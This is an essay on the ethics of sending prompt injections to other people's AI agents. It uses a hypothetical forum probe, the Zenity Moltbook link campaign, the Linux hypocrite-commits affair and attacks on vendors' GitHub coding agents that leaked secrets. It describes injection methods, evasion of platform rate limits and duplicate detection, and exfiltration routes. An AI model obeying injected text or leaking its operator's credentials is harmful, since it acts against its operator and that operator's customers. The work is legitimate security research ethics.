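# The ethics of sending adversarial instructions to other people's AI agents in security research

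## What it means to instruct someone else's agent, and the standards that apply

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running commands, sending messages or browsing the web. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for what it does. An agent reads a lot of text that its operator didn't write, such as web pages, emails and bug reports, and any of it can change what the agent does next. A prompt injection is text that someone places where an agent will read it, in order to make the agent do something its operator did not ask for. This is useful to criminals, to security researchers who want to learn which agents are open to attack, and to defenders who want to stop an agent that has broken into their systems.

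The ethical problems start with third-party agents, which are run by someone other than the person writing the instruction. The writer is then using a machine, an account and often private records whose owner has not consented. Researchers have to decide when this is legitimate, what they owe the people affected once a weakness has come to light, and whether defenders should use the attackers' method at all. The ethical framework that security researchers still cite on these questions dates from 2012 and was not written with such agents in mind.

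### How a stranger's sentence becomes a command

Suppose Ines owns a bicycle repair shop and runs an agent that answers the shop's email, compares part prices online, and follows the public issue tracker for the free booking software the shop uses, where outsiders can report faults. The agent can send email and order parts on the shop's card. Paul, her mechanic, tells it to find cheap brake pads, and it opens a forum page where hobbyists compare them. Tom, a security researcher who has never heard of the shop, has left a comment there asking any AI agent that reads the page to email him a short greeting.

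The agent may well send it. The software around the model joins Ines's standing instructions, Paul's request and the text of the forum page into one long passage, and the model produces the next step from all of it. An ordinary price-comparison program would store Tom's comment in a separate field, where, barring a bug, nothing he wrote could make the program send mail, but the model has no such field. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) attributes the problem to the way many applications put developers' instructions and outsiders' data into a single context, in ordinary language, with no reliable way to keep the two apart. Developers mark off outside text, screen it with classifiers and train models to give it less authority, all of which *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) lists among the known defences. These measures can lower the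 odds that an agent obeys outside text, but the model still has no separate field for it.

Tom could instead have filed an issue against the booking software or emailed the shop, and the agent would have processed his sentence in the same way. These routes are nearly equivalent technically, but they differ morally because they reach different people. An email goes to one shop that Tom chose, an issue goes to whoever follows that project, and a forum comment goes to anyone whose agent happens to read it.

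How much harm obedience causes depends mostly on what Ines has allowed her agent to do. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a report for the security company Forcepoint, Sewani points out that an agent that can only summarise pages is a low risk, while one that can send emails, run commands or make payments is a valuable target. The harm also depends on the payload, the part of an injection that tells the agent what to do, and Tom's is mild. His comment is a probe, an injection that someone sends to learn whether an agent obeys, with an effect meant to be harmless. It may not be entirely harmless, because the greeting will arrive from the shop's own address, perhaps with the shop's name and telephone number beneath it, and Tom will then know something that Ines does not, which is that her agent takes orders from strangers.

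### The people behind the agent

Ines is the operator. Paul is the user, and Tom has interrupted his errand. A model provider supplies the language model, and another company may have built the agent around it; both may have to answer for the result. The forum is the platform, and it carries Tom's comment without having agreed to host an experiment. The agent can also open a mailbox containing the names, addresses and complaints of the shop's customers, who have probably never heard of the agent or Tom.

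Tom could not draw up this list even if he wanted to. A web page's author cannot control who reads it, and an agent running in a data centre may leave no trace of the shop it works for. Tom learns of one operator if the greeting reaches him, but he learns nothing if an agent obeys in some other way or sends the greeting to the wrong place. His comment also stays up after he has lost interest, and an agent that reads it next year may have tools that no agent had when he wrote it.

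*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a test suite for injections, argues in its ethics statement that a published catalogue of attack forms helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker can plant content but cannot control whether or when an agent reads it. That is a fair point about publishing a catalogue. On a live forum, though, the same lack of control counts against the sender, who cannot keep a hospital's agent, for example, from reading the planted text.

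### What the Menlo Report asks

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) adapts the principles of the Belmont Report, the 1979 guide to research on human beings in medicine and the behavioural sciences, into ethical guidance for computer-security research. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for the work. The guidance has no enforcement mechanism.

The working group's most useful proposal here was to decide whether research needs review by asking whether it could harm human beings, whoever or whatever its direct target is. Researchers who study software often conclude that they have no human subjects and therefore need no review. The group also noted that American rules on human-subject research count manipulating a person's environment as an intervention, and that this could include manipulating that person's computing devices. On that reading, Tom intervenes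 in Ines's affairs as soon as her agent obeys him, even though he never communicated with her directly.

Respect for persons, the first of the four principles, is mainly about informed consent. The researcher gives notice, and the subject understands it, agrees freely and may withdraw. None of this can happen between Tom and the agent. The agent's compliance cannot substitute for Ines's consent, because compliance is the defect Tom is looking for. Her consent would also have limits. *The Menlo Report* warns that one person's agreement does not bind the other members of a group, and by similar reasoning Ines can volunteer her agent for a test but cannot volunteer her customers' letters on her own authority.

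An ethics board may waive the consent requirement, however, if the research carries no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, the research could not practicably go ahead without it, and the subjects get further information afterwards where appropriate. The working group expected boards to grant such waivers often. Its example was a study of a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under criminal control, where nobody could inform the owners of hundreds of thousands of infected home computers. It also allowed that a platform or network provider might consent on its customers' behalf. The forum's consent would be of limited help to Tom, because the forum has an agreement with the people who post there and perhaps none with Ines, whose agent only read a page. The company that hosts her agent would be a better proxy. A researcher who works alone also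 has no board to ask for a waiver and cannot grant one to himself.

Beneficence requires researchers to weigh harms and benefits systematically for everyone affected, counting benefits to society but not to their own careers. The principle allows some risk, which boards should compare with the risks people already face in ordinary computer use. That comparison is about the best argument Tom has, because agents on the open web already encounter more harmful instructions than his. But he must also plan for the possibility that he is wrong, with a list of people to notify and a way to stop the study, because deleting his comment would not undo a greeting that an agent had already sent, or a parts order that a badly built agent had placed instead.

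Justice concerns who carries the burden of research. The working group objected to choosing subjects for convenience, and an open probe selects them in a particularly unfair way, because the agents that respond are the poorly protected ones. Many of their operators will be people like Ines, with no security staff, who have to deal with the incident while vendors and the public gain the knowledge. Publication can add to that burden, since criminals may exploit a published weakness before anyone can repair it. This is the usual argument for an embargo, a delay between the private report and the public one.

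Under the principle of respect for law and public interest, researchers should find out which laws, contracts and terms of service apply, be open about their methods, and answer for the results. An ethics board's waiver does not remove legal liability where a statute requires authorisation, meaning permission from someone entitled to give it. It is hard to say whether a forum comment can amount to unauthorised access under anti-hacking law. Tom can more easily meet the standard of openness by signing his comment, explaining its purpose and leaving an address for complaints. However, a signed comment is easier for an agent to recognise as a test, which may spoil the measurement.

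### Testing on one's own agents

Academic researchers usually avoid these problems by attacking only agents they run themselves, in closed environments. For *MUZZLE*, for example, Syros and colleagues built a system that automatically searches for injections that work against web agents. It found 44 attacks across four web applications. Every attack took place inside a simulated web with its own mail, shopping and discussion sites, so no live services or real users' data were involved. The team reported the attacks to the makers of the two agents they had tested, but neither had replied by 16 June 2026.

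A harder case is testing the route from an outside service to the agent. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) deals with MCP servers, which connect language models to outside tools and data. To prove that an attacker could reach a model through such a connector, a researcher would normally plant an injection in the outside source, where strangers' agents might find it too. Instead, the researchers first placed a meaningless marker in the remote source, checked that the connector fetched it, and took it down. Then they replaced the fetched marker with the injection on their own machine, so the hostile text never sat on anyone else's service. They left out any tool whose test would have involved irreversible operations, affected resources outside their control or exposed other users, and they accepted that this limited the number of tools they could test directly.

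Tom could do the same. He could post a nonsense word on the brake-pad forum, let his own agent fetch the page, and add the instruction only on his own computer. This would show him, without involving Ines, whether a forum comment can steer that kind of agent. Researchers also test commercial products. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) tested nine production agents, including OpenAI Codex and Google Gemini CLI, with injections that lie dormant until a chosen trigger appears. The injections succeeded in 43 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on the agent.

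Tom would not learn from a closed test how many shops like Ines's are exposed, because the result depends heavily on the set-up. In *SKILLSECURER*, Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) took five "skills", packages of instructions that extend what an agent can do, and ran each with six different models in a sealed container with mock services. They hid payloads in the tickets, pull requests and web pages that the skills read. The attack worked in 13 of 30 combinations. One model fell for none of the five attacks and two models fell for four, and some models carried out an attack after describing it as suspicious. They note that real impact also depends on the agent's permissions, on its sandbox (the barrier between it and the rest of the machine) and on whether a person must approve its actions. Researchers choose those settings in a closed test, but in the bicycle shop Ines chose them or accepted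 the defaults.

High success rates from the laboratory therefore need careful interpretation. In one comparison, Syros and colleagues succeeded in 26 of 30 runs, while an older method's fixed templates succeeded in 6, but none of the agents they evaluated had any dedicated defence against injection. The result is strong evidence that the search method is effective, but it provides little evidence about how vulnerable agents now in use are. This gap is the main scientific argument for testing deployed agents.

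### What is already on the open web

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) described a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The team searched for typical phrases, had a language model sort the hits by intent, and checked the results by hand. Most hits were educational material about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep agents away. A small number aimed to steal data, and some would wipe the reader's machine. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute count, so outsiders can't tell whether the increase was a handful of cases or thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media.

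Forcepoint's report came out in the same week. In it, Sewani described ten injections on live sites. One gave complete instructions for a $5,000 payment, another contained a command to delete files, and another was a hidden footer that asked agents to credit the site's author and sprinkle the word "cows" through their summaries. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, though Sewani took the reuse of templates across sites as a sign of organised tooling.

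Google thought the attempted data theft in its report was a site author's experiment. Sewani suspected that one harmless-looking payload was a test to find vulnerable systems before a real attack. A researcher's probe can look exactly like a criminal's first attempt from the outside, so whoever finds Tom's comment will have to spend time working out which it is.

Khodayari and colleagues made the fullest count, searching 1.2 billion web addresses and confirming 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in every million. They searched by keyword, so they will have missed injections with unusual wording. Site operators had placed 80.6 per cent of the injections. Only 1.8 per cent came from comments and similar user contributions, which is Tom's route. The team then ran 5,200 trials with 13 models. Compliance peaked at 8 per cent, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell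 to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the model received the page with its structure intact. These trials tested summarising under controlled conditions, and none of the three studies measured how often a working agent with a mailbox and a payment card follows injected instructions.

### Four positions

People who accept all of these facts can still disagree about Tom. The strictest view is that a sender always needs permission. An agent acts with its operator's accounts and in its operator's name, so only the operator, or someone the operator has authorized, may decide to test it. A sender who cannot identify the operator cannot promise that the test is harmless. The Menlo principles are close to this view but less strict, since they allow for waivers.

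Others hold that good-faith probing with harmless effects can be justified without permission. They argue that criminals do not ask permission, that nobody can find the operators most at risk in advance, and that closed tests leave the size of the danger unknown. If the researcher sends only a signed greeting and reports what comes back, Ines loses very little and may avoid a large loss. The botnet example supports this view. The weakness of the view is that the researcher, who has a stake in running the test, decides for himself whether the effect is harmless and whether the marker method would have answered his question.

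A third position, based on property rights, is that owners may put any instructions they like on their own pages and machines, because nobody made the agent visit. Site owners have long used a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay out of certain areas. Agents do not consistently comply, so on this view an owner who writes something blunter is only protecting their site. This argument would cover an instruction on Ines's own website, but not Tom's, which he posted on someone else's forum. Taken literally, it would also excuse the pages Google found with commands to delete the visitor's files, and it is hard to see how owning a page could give anyone that right over a visitor's computer.

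The last position is that defenders should not use attackers' methods, even against intruders on their own systems. A planted instruction works on harmless agents as well as malicious ones. Each respectable use also makes hostile text more common and harder to treat as a warning sign. *The Menlo Report* gives this view some support, as it lists "active counterattack measures" among the practices in which early researchers had neglected or misapplied ethics. A defender can reply that text that only makes an intruder stop is much milder than a counterattack.

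### Questions for every case

Much of the disagreement turns on particulars, so the same six questions are worth putting to each case. Tom's comment shows how they work.

1. Whose agent was it? Tom has no idea until a greeting arrives, and perhaps not even then.
2. Who agreed? Neither Ines nor the forum did, and no ethics board stood in for them.
3. Who approached whom? The agent opened the page of its own accord, which counts for something, but Tom had addressed his comment to every agent that might come by, on a site he does not own.
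4. What was the effect? One short email, which also revealed the shop's address and its agent's weakness to a stranger.
5. Could anyone undo it? Tom can take the comment down and delete the email. He cannot undo what other agents may have done with the same sentence.
6. Whom did the sender tell, and when? So far, nobody. If Tom writes to Ines that afternoon his case looks a good deal better than if she first reads about her shop in his conference paper.

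## Moltbook, 2026: a thousand strangers' agents directed without their operators' consent

In early 2026 the security company Zenity ran an experiment like Tom's on a much larger scale. Its researchers published posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and recorded visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses to a website linked in the posts. As far as their account shows, they did not ask the agents' operators for consent. The effect on each agent was minimal, so the case is a good test of whether a harmless effect is enough to justify a probe.

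### The network and the plan

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a discussion site that looks much like Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topic forums called submolts, and humans can read them. Agents typically join through OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs all the time on its owner's machine and may have access to email, files and a browser. An operator who connects an agent installs instructions that recommend a "heartbeat", a routine that sends the agent back to Moltbook every 30 minutes. Nobody has to approve what it reads there. If Ines had connected the bicycle shop's agent, strangers' text could have reached it dozens of times a day without anyone at the shop opening a page.

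The researchers had started by observing Moltbook. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* described posts written to make agents transfer cryptocurrency, and comments in which other agents warned against these posts. Reading the posts did not let the team verify whether any of the attacks had worked.

Zenity Labs' more ambitious follow-up, *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, aimed to find out how many agents were really active, where they were running, and whether posts could direct large numbers of them. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* names the researchers as Stav Cohen and Joao Donato. They planned to publish posts that would lead agents to a link, and to log each visitor's IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet.

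### The campaign

The researchers wrote the first post by hand. It got five upvotes, a few comments and some visits before newer posts buried it. When they posted it again, Moltbook suspended the account for 24 hours because the site blocks duplicate posts. Another duplicate led to a week's suspension. A reworded version got no votes or comments.

The team then tested draft posts privately on their own agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and on Claude Sonnet and Opus. They copied the list of new posts that Moltbook sends to agents onto their own server, replaced one post with a draft, and had the agents read it. They recorded whether each agent ignored the draft, voted for it, commented on it or followed its link. Posts that told a story and raised a question did better than plain injections, which mostly failed. The team settled on posts about an initiative to help agents coordinate, although the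 purpose of the link was to log whoever followed it.

On the live site, a new account could post only once every two hours, or every half hour after its first day, and posts dropped out of sight within minutes. The researchers therefore created several accounts, let them age past the first day and ran them all from one place. They automated the writing and varied the persona, tone and structure so that the posts would "bypass similarity detection". They also used their accounts to upvote the campaign's posts. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the team.

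Zenity Labs counted over 1,000 unique addresses and more than 1,600 visits from more than 70 countries in less than a week. The United States accounted for 468 addresses, Germany for 72 and the United Kingdom for 33. The team plotted each address as a point on a public world map. A Zenity product page gives lower figures, over 900 endpoints and over 1,400 requests, which are probably an earlier count from the same campaign. By the end, other agents had begun to publish their own versions of the posts.

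"To do this responsibly, we chose a benign action: mapping," the researchers write. They say little else about ethics, except to note several times that an attacker could have done much worse. They mention no ethics review, no notice to operators before or after the campaign, and no contact with Moltbook. Some of this may have happened, but readers have no reason to assume it did.

### What a visit proves

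An IP address does not reliably identify a single agent, because several agents can share one address and an agent can change addresses between visits. Humans also read Moltbook. The researchers state that they recorded only agents, but they do not explain how they excluded people or search engines that followed the same link.

The campaign also couldn't support the researchers' conclusion that the network was relatively small. They counted only agents that checked in during the few minutes when a post was visible and then followed the link. They rightly called their figure a lower bound, which can't show that a population is small. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) used an archive of Moltbook's first nine days and reported up to 10,037 agents active within 24 hours. Not all of these were independent, since 13.7 per cent of the agents in the archive showed signs of coordination,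 such as duplicate content or numbered names, but the total is still far above the campaign's count.

It is also unclear how much control the visits demonstrate. Following links is normal on a social network, and an operator who signs an agent up may want it to follow them. In the rehearsal, blunt commands failed and interesting posts succeeded, which supports this reading. Getting an agent to open a page that an attacker controls is a useful first step for the attacker, since the page can contain further instructions. But the agent may still refuse to hand over a password, and the campaign did not test whether it would.

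It is hard to defend the campaign by saying that opening a link is too ordinary for any operator to object to, because a thousand opened links would then be weak evidence that Zenity could have turned the agents into a botnet. If the visits do show that outsiders had taken control of the agents, the operators had much more to object to.

### The case for running it

There is still a decent case for the campaign. The researchers used Moltbook's documented functions and did not break into anything. Every website sees its visitors' addresses, so an agent that follows links reveals its address to each site it visits. The operators had also joined a network whose purpose is for agents to read what strangers write. Zenity makes a similar point when it compares Moltbook with a botnet, noting that Moltbook's users "opted in voluntarily".

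The agents were already encountering far worse. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) classified 228,684 Moltbook posts and judged 3,378 of them malicious, about one in 70. These included attempts to steal credentials and to run commands on the agents' machines. By the Menlo comparison with everyday risks, one more link adds very little risk.

The rehearsal could not have replaced the live test, just as a closed test could not have shown Tom how many shops were exposed. It could not have shown that strangers' agents would pass the posts on. The public also had an interest in having Moltbook's claims checked, because the site displayed enormous comment counts and many people believed them.

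These arguments would justify posting a link from one account with an honest description of its purpose. Zenity's campaign went further in several ways, and each needs its own defence.

### Objections to the way Zenity did it

The researchers' claim to have used only intended functions is hard to reconcile with their own account. Moltbook promoted a model of one agent per person, limited how often each could post and blocked near-duplicates, and the team worked around all three. Their automated posts made the main forum slightly worse for everyone else, when it was already so full of cryptocurrency spam that ordinary posts vanished within moments, though showing that the limits were feeble was arguably useful. The extra accounts and votes mostly added speed and reach. A single account, which could publish up to 48 posts a day after its first day, would have taken longer to produce a map but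 could still have shown whether strangers' agents followed the link.

Consent is a harder question. 10a Labs describes Moltbook agents as having "delegated agency", because people write the files that set an agent's character and rules, and the agent acts on them. On this view, Ines has delegated reading and browsing to her agent, which includes visiting a web page, but she has not authorised it to enrol her shop in a study. This distinction matters more once somebody records the visit and publishes a map, though it may seem pedantic for the visit alone.

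Zenity could hardly have asked a thousand unknown operators in advance, and *The Menlo Report* allows for that in its botnet example. But Moltbook's agreement would have counted for more than that of Tom's forum, because Moltbook had a relationship with the operators who had registered their agents that Tom's forum did not have with Ines. It could also have reached them through its announcements forum, which new agents followed by default and where nobody had posted for two weeks. Moltbook might have refused to help because the research threatened to embarrass it, and outsiders shouldn't need a company's permission to check its public claims. These are reasonable excuses for not asking Moltbook beforehand, but they don't explain why the researchers report no attempt to inform anyone afterwards.

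Zenity's log of IP addresses raises a separate problem, because EU law treats an IP address as personal data in many circumstances, for example when its holder can lawfully find out who was using the connection. Germany, the Netherlands, France and Spain alone accounted for 146 of the addresses. Zenity may have had a lawful basis for collecting them, such as a legitimate interest in security research, but the researchers do not discuss one or say how long they would keep the log.

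The public map probably exposes few people, because an IP address usually leads to a town or a data centre rather than a house. The log behind it is more sensitive because it lists about a thousand internet connections used by agents that apparently follow strangers' links, which would be useful to a criminal. The researchers could have recorded each visitor's country and deleted the address after counting.

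Zenity could delete its own posts but not the versions that other agents had published under their operators' accounts. The researchers do not say whether those versions kept the link. If they did, Zenity still controlled the linked page and could have emptied it as a safeguard. But the company would have to keep the web address for as long as any copy survived, because whoever bought it next would receive the visitors. The team had good reason to expect copying. Their earlier post had described malicious content that agents passed on to one another, and they designed the new posts to appeal to the same agents. They reported the copies as a notable finding and described no plan for containing them.

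Zenity also had a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells software that protects agents and cites the campaign on the page advertising that software. This doesn't make the findings false, but the company stood to gain from a striking result while other people bore the risk, however small. Nobody outside the company seems to have weighed that gain against the risk.

### The "hypocrite commits"

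Security researchers had already argued over a similar experiment on people. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches, or proposed code changes, to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on billions of devices. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, review patches before accepting them. Wu and Lu's paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, used the term "hypocrite commit" for a patch that fixes a minor fault while quietly introducing a serious one.

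The researchers sent three such patches, each changing fewer than five lines. By their account, as soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch and supplied a correct fix. They wrote that the flawed code never left the email exchange. They argued that they were studying the patching process, not individuals, and reported that the university's institutional review board, the American equivalent of an ethics committee, had found that this was not human research.

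The board had reached that finding only after the experiment was over. In *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) admitted that they had not applied to it at the start, saying they did not think they were doing human research. They also admitted wasting the maintainers' time. By then a leading conference, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, had accepted the paper. Sarah Jamie Lewis and other researchers objected in a letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that the study had experimented on developers with no sign of ethical approval, but the symposium kept the paper.

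According to Corbet (2021), in *An update on the UMN affair*, the larger row began in April 2021, when another Minnesota developer submitted a separate, faulty patch from an experimental code-analysis tool and kernel developers suspected that the university was testing them again. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, banned the university's contributions. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then had developers recheck 435 earlier changes linked to the university, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. According to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), 85 developers did the checking.

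The researchers apologised in *An open letter to the Linux community* (Lu, 2021) and explained that they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout for the hypocrite patches". Kroah-Hartman replied that there was nothing further to discuss until the university had taken the steps the Linux Foundation had asked for. Giacomo Tesio, a mailing list contributor, thanked the researchers for a valuable discovery that he said they could have made only in secret. Willy Tarreau answered that people review patches in the evening in their spare time, that everyone already knew the weakness existed, and that Tesio could help by reviewing some patches. Relations improved in May, when Cook (2021), writing on the kernel mailing list, accepted a further apology and thanked the Minnesota group for the bugs it had fixed in good faith.

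The symposium's programme committee had meanwhile reopened the case. In its statement, IEEE S&P (2021) acknowledged that one reviewer had raised a possible ethical concern and that the others had missed it. The committee regretted letting Wu and Lu seek an ethics determination after the experiment, and found that they had given the university's board too little detail about the experiment. It concluded that the paper did not follow the principles of *The Menlo Report*. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it.

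The committee was also unimpressed by the science. Kernel developers had accepted none of the three flawed patches, but not necessarily because of the flaws, so the experiment gave no convincing support for the paper's main claims. The committee thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have taught as much or more, with much less potential for harm. Much of the paper's evidence came from old records, which Wu and Lu could study without deceiving anyone. They examined 138 earlier patches that had introduced vulnerabilities by accident, and estimated from past reviews how often maintainers caught a certain kind of memory error. The rate was about 19 per cent when the patch involved code running in parallel, against 57 per cent in the baseline group.

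### What changes when the reader is an agent

Zenity's campaign was clearly better than the Minnesota Linux experiment in two ways. First, some of the anger at the Minnesota researchers arose because they had fooled people. One maintainer had apparently tried to coach the supposed newcomer, and so lost time and probably some goodwill towards the next one. Zenity's posts were directed at agents, which have no free time to lose, and used at most a little of each operator's computing. Second, the Minnesota experiment was safe only if the researchers stepped in before anyone applied a patch, whereas Zenity's posts led to a harmless page even if every agent followed them exactly.

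The objection about consent does apply to Moltbook. IEEE S&P's committee never settled whether the maintainers were human subjects, but it had "no doubt" that the study had violated the autonomy of secondary stakeholders, meaning people who are affected by research but are not its direct subjects. The operators of Moltbook agents fit that description well. Zenity therefore cannot answer the objection by saying that it tested only software, just as Wu and Lu could not answer it by saying that they studied only a process.

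Zenity also deceived the people who run or read Moltbook. Its several accounts passed for separate participants, and anyone who looked at the post with 35 upvotes would have assumed that all of them were independent, when 14 were not. Similarly, the Linux board's report, which Machek (2021) quoted on the mailing list, described the Minnesota patches as sent "under false identities".

The Minnesota researchers' excuse for secrecy, however, works less well for agents. A maintainer who knows about a test will read patches more carefully, but telling Ines about a test does not make her agent more suspicious unless she changes its settings. One LWN reader thought the Minnesota patches were much like the fake scam emails that employers send to see which of their staff click. Another replied that somebody senior has approved such an exercise and that staff have usually accepted terms of use that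 allow it. That arrangement would suit agents well, because the operator or the platform can agree to a test without the agent being told.

In the same discussion, one of the researchers who had complained to the symposium argued that democratic countries hold publicly funded research to a much higher standard than private business. This is largely right as a description of institutions, and Zenity may have had no ethics board to consult. But it is hard to see why Ines should receive less care because the person testing her agent works for a company.

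The gap between the two standards has grown since. After the Minnesota case, the symposium created an ethics committee that can reject papers regardless of technical merit, while a company that publishes its results on its own blog does not have to satisfy any such committee. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, cite the case as one of the controversies behind the growing interest in research ethics at security conferences.

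### Researchers who only watched

Other teams studied Moltbook without directing anyone's agent. Zhang and colleagues used a public archive of 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments, which its creators had collected without interacting with the site. Activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which gave them a rough idea of where the operators were. This is much less precise than Zenity's map, but it didn't require anyone to log addresses.

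Zhang and colleagues could also study how agents responded to attacks that others had posted. About 4.9 per cent of responses complied, 7.5 per cent were defensive, and 17 per cent treated the attack as an interesting topic for discussion. They could report on one probe without sending their own, because an anonymous account had hidden an instruction in a post to find out which agents would reply with a code word and their username.

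Observing agents raises ethical problems too. The same team found 572 strings that looked like API keys, the passwords that let a program use an online service, in content from 101 agents. The operators had agreed to neither that search nor Zenity's campaign. 10a Labs reported that it had used only public features, checked its work against Moltbook's terms of service, and destroyed any sensitive data when the study ended. Zenity Labs gives no comparable account of what it did with its log. Still, reading a public post differs importantly from Zenity's campaign because it does not make anyone's machine do anything.

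Observers could not see whether an agent did anything outside Moltbook. An agent may write that it will comply and then do nothing, or it may follow a link without commenting. To measure this, someone has to show live agents a link or obtain records from the people who run them. Zenity could have shown agents a link using one account and a truthful label. The linked page could have explained the study to any operator who found the visit in their records and given them an address for complaints. The team would probably have had fewer visitors and a less impressive map.

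## Probes aimed at software vendors' own agents

Zenity did not know whose agents it was directing. A researcher who files an issue on one of Anthropic's or Google's public GitHub repositories knows who runs the agent that will read it, because these companies use their own coding agents to manage their projects there. Anthropic and OpenAI also pay outsiders who report security weaknesses. Such a probe can therefore have the operator's permission, which Zenity's campaign lacked, provided that the permission covers what the researcher does.

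### Why vendors' repositories attract researchers

On GitHub, agents now sort issues, review pull requests (proposed changes to the code), run commands during automated tests and write some of the fixes. Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that anyone with an account can file an issue, while the agent that reads it may have access to a command line, a token that can change the repository and the project's other secrets. Google's agent for its Gemini CLI project ran on every new issue from any user and approved its own actions because no person was there to do so, according to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on a 2026 conference talk.

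A researcher can reach an agent like this for free, and the result matters to the vendor's many customers as well as the vendor, because they install the same software. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* reports that over 12,000 public workflows (automated routines attached to a repository) use Anthropic's Claude Code Action and over 1,000 use Google's equivalent. Researchers had already used titles and comments to take credentials from Anthropic's, Google's and GitHub's agents, as described in the "Comment and Control" reports of April 2026.

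### Meged's tests of three vendors

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, builds agents that attack software in order to test it. In 2026 he used the same techniques against the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in each vendor's own repository. Witts (2026) explains in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that he chose the vendors' own projects, with default settings, so that nobody could blame the results on a customer's mistake.

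Meged attacked Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, in three rounds over about three months. In the first, an issue led the agent to run a command that 23 checks had passed as harmless, and it leaked the repository's GitHub token, Anthropic's API key and the other workflow secrets. Anthropic then removed most of the agent's ability to run commands. Meged found that it could still read files outside its permitted area, and he got the secrets out through a report that the agent itself published. After Anthropic closed that route, he got them out through the public download counters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that Anthropic paid bounties across the rounds.

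Meged bypassed a limit on which commands Google's agent could run and reached credentials that the software was supposed to keep from the agent. Google rated the fault 10.0, the top of the standard severity scale, and redesigned how Gemini CLI determines what to trust. OpenAI used one agent to classify each new issue and another, with more power, to apply the labels. Meged got the weaker agent to leave instructions that the stronger one treated as its own, and OpenAI responded by separating the two jobs. According to Witts, the vendors have patched all the faults.

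Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, lists a supply-chain compromise (tampering with software that other people install) among the things the researchers demonstrated, but then describes it, in Google's case, as something the theft could have led to. Taking a token and reporting it is much less serious than using it to alter Claude Code, which millions of people install. None of these reports mentions an altered release.

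### What made the tests legitimate

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI bore most of the risk and were also the ones that could fix the faults. Unlike Ines, they have security staff, and they had chosen to let strangers' text trigger an agent with access to secrets. Their fixes also protect customers who would probably never have found the weakness themselves.

Anthropic's payments suggest that it welcomed the reports. However, a payment cannot give permission retroactively, just as the Minnesota ethics board could not approve the Linux experiment after it was over. Before filing his issues, Meged needed permission from each vendor, either in its published terms or in a message it had sent. Help Net Security does not report what permission he had in advance or what he did with the secrets he recovered.

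He may also not have needed the live repositories. He could have exposed the same faults in the code by installing the software in his own repository, with the same default settings and worthless secrets. A vendor might then have replied that its own set-up was safer, and the live test ruled out that reply. But this advantage applied mostly to the first test. After the first report, Anthropic knew that its own repository was vulnerable, so a private copy would have been good enough for later rounds.

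The download counters raise a smaller problem because they belong to Hugging Face, which was not one of the companies under test, and Anthropic could not give permission on its behalf. A few false downloads do very little harm, but they show how easily a test of one company's agent can affect another company's service.

### What a bug bounty permits

A bug bounty is a vendor's standing offer to pay for reports of weaknesses that researchers find within stated limits. It may include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. The promise binds the company that makes it, but does not settle whether a researcher has broken anti-hacking laws.

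As of November 2025, OpenAI's security bounty rules authorise testing that complies with the policy, on listed systems only. Researchers must use their own accounts unless OpenAI agrees otherwise, and must not violate privacy, disrupt systems or destroy data. If they come across other people's data or OpenAI's confidential data, they must stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies. They must keep the details of their findings confidential until OpenAI agrees to their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. Researchers who use threats lose the safe harbour.

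Those rules excluded model outputs unless they had a security effect that OpenAI could verify directly. In March, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty, which explicitly covers text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. The injection must work at least half the time. SecurityWeek reports that the new programme follows the older one's rules with several additions. One addition, reported in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, is that the "victim" must be a test account belonging to the researcher, and the testing must not put real accounts at risk. Under these terms, Tom could attack a ChatGPT agent that he had set up himself, but he could not claim OpenAI's permission for whatever his comment on the brake-pad forum did to Ines.

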